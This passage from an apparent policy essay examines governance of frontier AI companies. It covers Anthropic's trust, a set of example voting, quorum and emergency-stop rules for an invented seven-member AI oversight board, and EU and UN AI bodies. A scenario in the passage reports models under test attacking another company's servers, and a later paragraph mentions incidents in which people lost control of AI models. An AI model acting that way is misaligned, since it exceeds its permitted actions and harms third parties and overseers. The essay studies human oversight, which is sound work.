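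Frazier calls the selection of the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees choose their successors, so the original choice may matter for a long time.

Others worry that the trust is too strong. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. The published documents support the first claim more clearly than the second, since they give the trust notice of certain decisions but a veto only over changes to its own shares. The trust's strongest power is indirect, because a board with four trust-appointed directors could replace the chief executive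 and investors could not prevent it.

The trust's power changes over time. While the founders hold their share and one of the trust's four seats is empty, the trust may not be able to win any board vote. With all four seats filled, its directors can decide any question that needs a simple majority, except where the founders and employees can overrule them. After the founders leave, the trust faces much less opposition, so its ability to choose its own members becomes a greater risk.

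### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic never meant the trust to intervene in ordinary business. In 2023 it argued that public benefit and commercial success usually go together, and that the trust was for extreme events. For example, the trustees could make sure that managers had reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. This division of labour is reasonable, but a board has to be able to act in an extreme event even if a seat is empty.

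The prospectus justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and says the plans for their departure keep flexibility in case circumstances change. The company can point to the risk that shareholders would otherwise push for faster releases. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer because the price was so high, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

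But protection from shareholders does not provide oversight of the founders. If they wanted a risky release, their share would also protect that decision from investors. Other experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect the offering, which raised $81.3 billion, to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

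### Documents still missing

In October 2026, loops listed three agreements that were not public and urged Anthropic to publish the first two immediately instead of waiting for the offering. On October 22, four days before the company filed its prospectus, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

| Document | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Trust agreement | How trustees vote and break ties, whether they stay on after their terms, and who can dissolve the trust |
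| Voting agreement | Whether the trust has promised to appoint directors in a particular way |
| Investors' rights agreement | What special powers the investors' director had before the offering |

The voting agreement may matter as much as the trust agreement. If it limited whom the trust could appoint, the trust could fill all four seats without having freely chosen all four directors.

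## A full set of rules for a seven-member AI oversight board

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic do not specify how to break some ties or who fills a seat if the usual appointer fails to. The example rules below settle both questions for an invented company, and no real body uses them.

The invented company has an outside oversight board, separate from its own directors. Its certificate of incorporation requires it to obey the oversight board's decisions. Each rule is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

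### The rules

1. *The board has seven seats. The company's directors fill two, the science ministry fills two and the national academy of sciences fills three. Members serve a single seven-year term, and one term ends each year.* No appointer has four seats, so none can approve a release with its own members alone. Even the academy's three would need a vote from the alternate (rule 8) or from another appointer's member. A fourth appointer, with a split of two, two, two and one, would add little. If each appointer's members voted together, the single member could never change the result of a four-vote decision. The academy has three seats because three members can order a temporary stop, and it has the least to gain from a rushed release.

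2. *The company may not release a model until the board approves it. The board decides what counts as a release.* If the board cannot decide, the model waits, because the company can release it later but cannot take it back. A company that could classify its own releases might call one a preview.

3. *Four people make a quorum, however many seats are empty. Members may attend by telephone or video.* If the quorum shrank as seats emptied, whoever could empty seats would gain control.

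4. *A release needs four votes in favour. An abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against.* Requiring five votes would catch slightly more dangerous releases (99.5% instead of 96.7%, if members judge independently). But with two seats empty, a release would then need all five remaining members, or four of them and the alternate.

5. *Any three members may stop a release, a test, a training run or a model already in use for 14 days. They do so by signing an order with their safety reasons, at any hour and without a meeting. The stop lapses unless four votes confirm it. Ending it early, or after the board has confirmed it, takes five votes. The same evidence can justify only one stop.* Three alarms out of seven justify a two-week pause, but not an indefinite one. This power has to be a condition in the company's certificate, because an ordinary Delaware board can act without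 a meeting only if all its members consent.

6. *An officer on the board's own staff is always on duty and may pause a model for up to 24 hours, once per incident.* Members sleep and travel, and some incidents do their damage within minutes.

7. *An appointer must choose a successor at least 30 days before a term ends, or within 60 days if a member leaves early. If it misses the deadline, a retired judge whom these rules name has 30 days to fill the seat for the rest of that term or for the new one. A substitute, also named here, acts if the judge does not.* The appointer loses its choice for one term and gets it back afterwards, so one missed deadline does not change the balance permanently.

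8. *The three appointers agree in advance on a neutral alternate and a reserve, who receive every document and attend every meeting. If a motion that needs four or five votes is one vote short, the alternate votes in place of one member who is absent, has a conflict of interest or has left the seat empty. The alternate can make up the quorum in the same way. Members without a conflict decide who has one, and the alternate decides whether the evidence for a second stop is new.* The alternate never casts an eighth vote, so the board is as cautious as a full one.

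9. *The board votes within 30 days of receiving complete test results. Members who vote against a release publish their safety reasons, and the company may ask for a second vote two weeks later. If that also fails, a reviewer whom the judge chooses may disqualify a vote that has no safety reason behind it, and the alternate votes in that member's place.* Without a deadline, members could block a release by never voting on it. The published reasons tell the company what to fix.

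10. *Only an outside arbitrator may remove a member, for misconduct, after five other members have asked for it. The member keeps voting until the arbitrator rules, unless the arbitrator suspends them.* Neither the company nor an appointer can dismiss anyone for an unwelcome vote.

11. *The company pays three years of the board's costs in advance into an account that it cannot draw on. Members may not work for the company or hold its shares while they serve or for two years afterwards.* Ben & Jerry's directors accused Unilever of withholding their pay during a dispute, and this rule removes that kind of pressure.

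12. *Changing these rules takes six votes, not counting the alternate's, and the written consent of the state's attorney general. No change affects a matter already before the board.* No two appointers together have more than five seats, so six votes must include members from all three. The attorney general's consent guards against a company that has won over six members.

### Six tests

| Test | Who takes part | Votes for and against | Result |
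|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty seats, vote on a release | Five members and the alternate | 3–2 before the alternate votes | 4–2 and released, or 3–3 and held back |
| One member has a conflict of interest | Six members and the alternate | 3–3 before the alternate votes | 4–3 and released, or 3–4 and held back |
| The ministry refuses for a year to fill two seats | Five members for up to 90 days, then seven | 4–1 during the gap, 4–3 after it | Released in both cases |
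| An urgent stop at night | The three members who answer | 3–0 | Stopped for 14 days |
| Three members stay away to prevent a vote on confirming a stop | Four members | 4–0 | Stop confirmed |
| The chief executive dismisses three hostile members | All seven members | 3–4 | Held back |

Two empty seats only slightly reduce the board's chance of approving a sound proposal when the alternate votes. If each member and the alternate independently approves 90% of sound proposals, a full board approves 99.7% of them. Five members alone would approve 91.9%, and five members plus the alternate would approve 98.4%.

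The ban on working for the company should also cover members' close relatives. Otherwise, the company could hire the husband of a member who usually opposes its releases. The member would have to step aside because she gains from his job, and an alternate's uncertain vote would replace an almost certain "no."

If the ministry refuses to act, its two seats stay empty for at most 90 days instead of a year, provided the judge meets the deadline. If the academy refused to fill any of its three seats, the other four members could still approve a release by four votes to none, or by three to one with the alternate's support.

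Suppose a model under test starts attacking another company's servers at 2 a.m., as OpenAI's models did in 2026. The duty officer pauses it and starts calling members. If each member has an even chance of answering within an hour, at least three answer 77% of the time and at least four only 50% of the time. The officer's pause gives the others a day to respond. If three members sign an order and nobody else supports it, the test may resume after 14 days.

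Members gain nothing by staying away, because the rules count only votes in favour. If two seats were empty and two of the remaining five members stayed away, the other three and the alternate would make a quorum of four and could confirm the stop if all four agreed. If the two absent members had come and voted "no", the count would have been three to two, and the alternate would still have decided the matter.

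In the last test, the release still fails by three votes to four because the removal rule lets the three members keep their votes while they dispute their dismissal. If their seats counted as empty, the vote would be three to one and the alternate could approve the release. A chief executive would then have a reason to dismiss members unlawfully just before a vote.

### Where the rules fail

The rules do not stop two appointers from working together. If the ministry wants the company to beat foreign rivals, its two members and the company's two can approve every release, and the academy's three members can only delay each one by two weeks. Requiring five votes would prevent this whenever all three of the academy's members took part, but it would also let them block every release. Four votes are better where the government is likely to be sceptical of the company. Five are better where it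 is likely to be the company's ally, even though empty seats do more harm under that rule.

The alternate is also a weak point. When one or two seats are empty and members are equally likely to vote either way, the alternate decides about 31% of motions, so a company that wanted to influence the board would start with the alternate. Drawing the alternate by lot from a pool for each vote would make this harder.

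If mass resignations leave only two members, nobody can order a 14-day stop, and the only check on models already in use is the duty officer's 24-hour pauses. This could last for up to 90 days, or longer if the judge is slow. The rules could let the judge appoint temporary members within a week in that case, but those members would know little about the company's models.

Waiting is also the wrong default when the release is a safety measure, such as an update that closes a security hole. The board could approve a category of small fixes in advance, but the company would have an incentive to describe larger changes as small fixes. None of these rules protects the board when every member relies on the same mistaken test report.

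### A five-member internal panel

An internal panel knows more than an outside board and can meet sooner, but its members are employees whom managers can promote, reassign or dismiss. The main change for an internal panel is that the company directors' safety committee does the jobs that outsiders do for the seven-member board.

| Rule | Outside board of seven | Internal panel of five |
|---|---|---|
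| Who chooses members | Three separate appointers | Directors' safety committee three, managers two |
| Quorum | 4 | 3 |
| Votes to approve a release | 4 | 3 |
| Temporary stop | 3 votes, for 14 days | 2 votes, for 3 days |
| Votes to lift a stop early | 5 | 4 |
| What happens to a tie | The neutral alternate votes | The directors' committee decides |
| Changing the rules | 6 votes and the attorney general's consent | 4 votes and the directors' committee's consent |

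The temporary stop can be short because the directors' committee should be able to meet within three days. If each member misses one meeting in five, the committee will lack its quorum of three at 5.8% of meetings, which is tolerable because it can meet again the next morning.

The panel does badly in the test with the hostile chief executive. If managers reassign two sceptical members, the other three still make a quorum and can approve a release unanimously. The directors' committee should therefore have to agree before anyone reassigns or dismisses a panel member, and it should set members' pay. Even then, the panel is only as independent as that committee. If the chief executive overrules the panel, they should tell the committee in writing before the release, so that the directors cannot later say they did not know.

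### A public regulator

For a public regulator, a law replaces the company's certificate, and a court can enforce the regulator's orders. The law must provide a right of appeal and a prompt hearing after any emergency stop, because a state that halts a business must justify doing so. It must also define which models need approval, or the regulator will spend its time on harmless ones.

The appointment rule would be hard to apply in the United States. The Constitution has the president nominate the heads of federal agencies, with the Senate's consent, so Congress could not give an academy three seats. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also probably dismiss members at will. A US regulator should therefore not have a neutral alternate, because a president could dismiss the four members who opposed a release and leave three allies who needed only the alternate's vote to approve it.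 With a fixed quorum of four and no alternate, those three could not approve anything.

Countries that can divide appointments among several institutions, as Albania does for its constitutional court, could keep most of the seven-member rules.

### How existing public AI bodies vote

Existing public AI bodies mostly advise, so their rules allow much more delay and vagueness than would work for a body that approves releases.

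| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | 27, one per member state | Each state | 14 for an opinion, 18 to change its rules |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | The European Commission | 31 for an alert about a model, 20 to request information |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No published number |

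The European AI Board advises the European Commission and member states on applying the EU AI Act. Its *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) direct members to seek consensus first. If a member asks for a formal vote, a proposal needs a simple majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Each state may send an alternate who can vote, which makes absences less likely. The voting rules set no quorum, but none is needed because a proposal must receive 14 votes in favour to pass.

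In written votes, by contrast, a state that does not reply within the time limit, which can be as short as five working days, counts as agreeing. An opinion could therefore pass with 13 written objections and no written support if the other 14 states stayed silent. The AI Board's chair and the Commission's AI Office can propose a written vote, so they benefit from silence. Any 14 states can end the written vote and demand a meeting. Counting silence as agreement is acceptable for advice, but a board that approved AI releases this way could approve them because members were on holiday and did not reply.

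The EU's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous general-purpose model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for such an alert, and its preamble justifies this by the possible consequences for the company. But an alert only obliges the AI Office to consider acting, so the threshold seems too high. The panel needs only a third of its members to request information from a company, and the same share would suit an alert. The panel's own rules may allow silence to count as a vote, which could make alerts easier to issue. Experts are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

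The AI Office must act on an alert or close it within two weeks. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. An official who wanted to avoid a decision could therefore keep asking questions. The regulation also sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

The Commission fills vacancies on the panel from a reserve list of qualified applicants, a quick remedy that an AI board could copy. The reserve list does nothing to prevent capture, because the Commission chooses both the members and the list. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, although the panel recommends them. The panel is active. According to the Commission, it held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about incidents in which people lost control of AI models.

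The UN's scientific panel publishes assessments of AI's opportunities and risks. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, gives members three-year terms and has them elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It sets no quorum or voting threshold and has no procedure for breaking a tie between the co-chairs or replacing a member who leaves.

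The appointment rule for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel has worked better than the World Trade Organization's. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the General Assembly appointed all 40 members together in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Under the WTO's consensus rule, either of the two opponents could have kept all 40 seats empty.

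The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI settles its disagreements informally. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. No member can veto the text, so the panel published on time. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it decides when members disagree or what counts as consensus. They also want rules on when members with a conflict of interest must step aside.

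The complaint matters more because four of the panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four people are too few to win a vote, but their objections might be enough to remove a sentence from a consensus report. Outsiders cannot tell, because the panel has not published how many objections that takes.

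According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel sets no rules and enforces nothing, so deadlock would do limited harm. A late or vague report would leave governments less informed, but they could still act.

### What published proposals leave out

Before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall's *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggested a solution to some of its gaps. A committee of experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 governments would review it. The experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council, or 27 votes, agreed to change it, but any government could add a footnote of dissent.

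This is one of the few proposals for an AI body that plan for disagreement, but it has two gaps. First, the council would also have to approve the finished report, by two thirds if it could not reach consensus. So 14 governments could apparently refuse approval, and the proposal does not make clear whether the experts' text would still be published. Second, the experts would need consensus on the annual report. Morse and colleagues try to make this easier by asking them to include all credible positions, which helps with scientific disputes but not with disputes over which positions are credible.

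For companies, the most concrete proposal is a mandatory safety committee. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state corporate law require one on the board of every AI startup. They compare it to the audit committees that American public companies must have. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would commission regular audits, oversee management and recommend safety procedures to the full board. A public list of researchers willing to serve would help companies find members.

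A legal requirement has an advantage over the voluntary structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient, and competitors subject to the same law would face the same burden. The independence requirement also offers some protection against capture, although the investors who elect a startup's directors would still influence who served.

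The proposal does not address deadlock. It sets no quorum, no rule for ties and no deadline for filling a seat. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, two of the three members would make a quorum. If each member independently missed one meeting in five, about 10% of meetings would lack a quorum, and with one seat empty, 36% would. Since the committee only makes recommendations, the company could carry on without a meeting. A startup that found its committee annoying would have little reason to replace a member who resigned.

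Three additions would fix most of this. The company could not release a model until the committee had reported on it in writing, though it could still release one against the committee's advice. An outside body, perhaps the one that keeps the list of researchers, would fill any seat that stayed empty for 60 days. A named substitute from the same list would attend when a member could not.

### A company that ignores the board

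The most basic objection to all these rules is that a company controls its models, servers and staff, so it can release a model however the board votes. OpenAI's directors validly dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

The objection is correct that voting rules alone can't make a company comply, since they only determine what the board has decided. An episode in June 2026 shows how much difference legal force makes. On June 12, Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic complied immediately, even though it thought the security weakness behind the order was minor. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

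That order had the force that private boards lack, but none of their safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Tucker and colleagues criticise it as a suspension that officials imposed and reversed at their own discretion. Rules on who can use a body's power, and how many of them must agree, matter more as that power grows.

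A private board can rely on others to enforce some of its decisions. If the certificate of incorporation forbids releases without the board's approval, a director who ignores that rule risks a lawsuit. An attorney general can also enforce an agreement with the company, as California's can with OpenAI. Cloud providers could agree in their contracts not to host a new model until they receive the board's signed approval, though this wouldn't constrain a company that owned its data centres. These arrangements take time to set up, so the board needs them in place before a dispute.

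Voting rules also matter because companies seldom defy a board openly. They can more easily argue that its decision was invalid, as employers did with the National Labor Relations Board's two-member decisions, or change who is eligible to sit on it, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's. A recorded vote by a board with a clear quorum and undisputed members is harder to challenge in these ways, and a judge can enforce it sooner.

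If the courts will not act and the government supports the company, the rules cannot stop the release. Customers, employees and foreign regulators could still see from the published count that the company had released the model without approval. Some of them could refuse to use it, and a regulator with its own powers could order it off the market.
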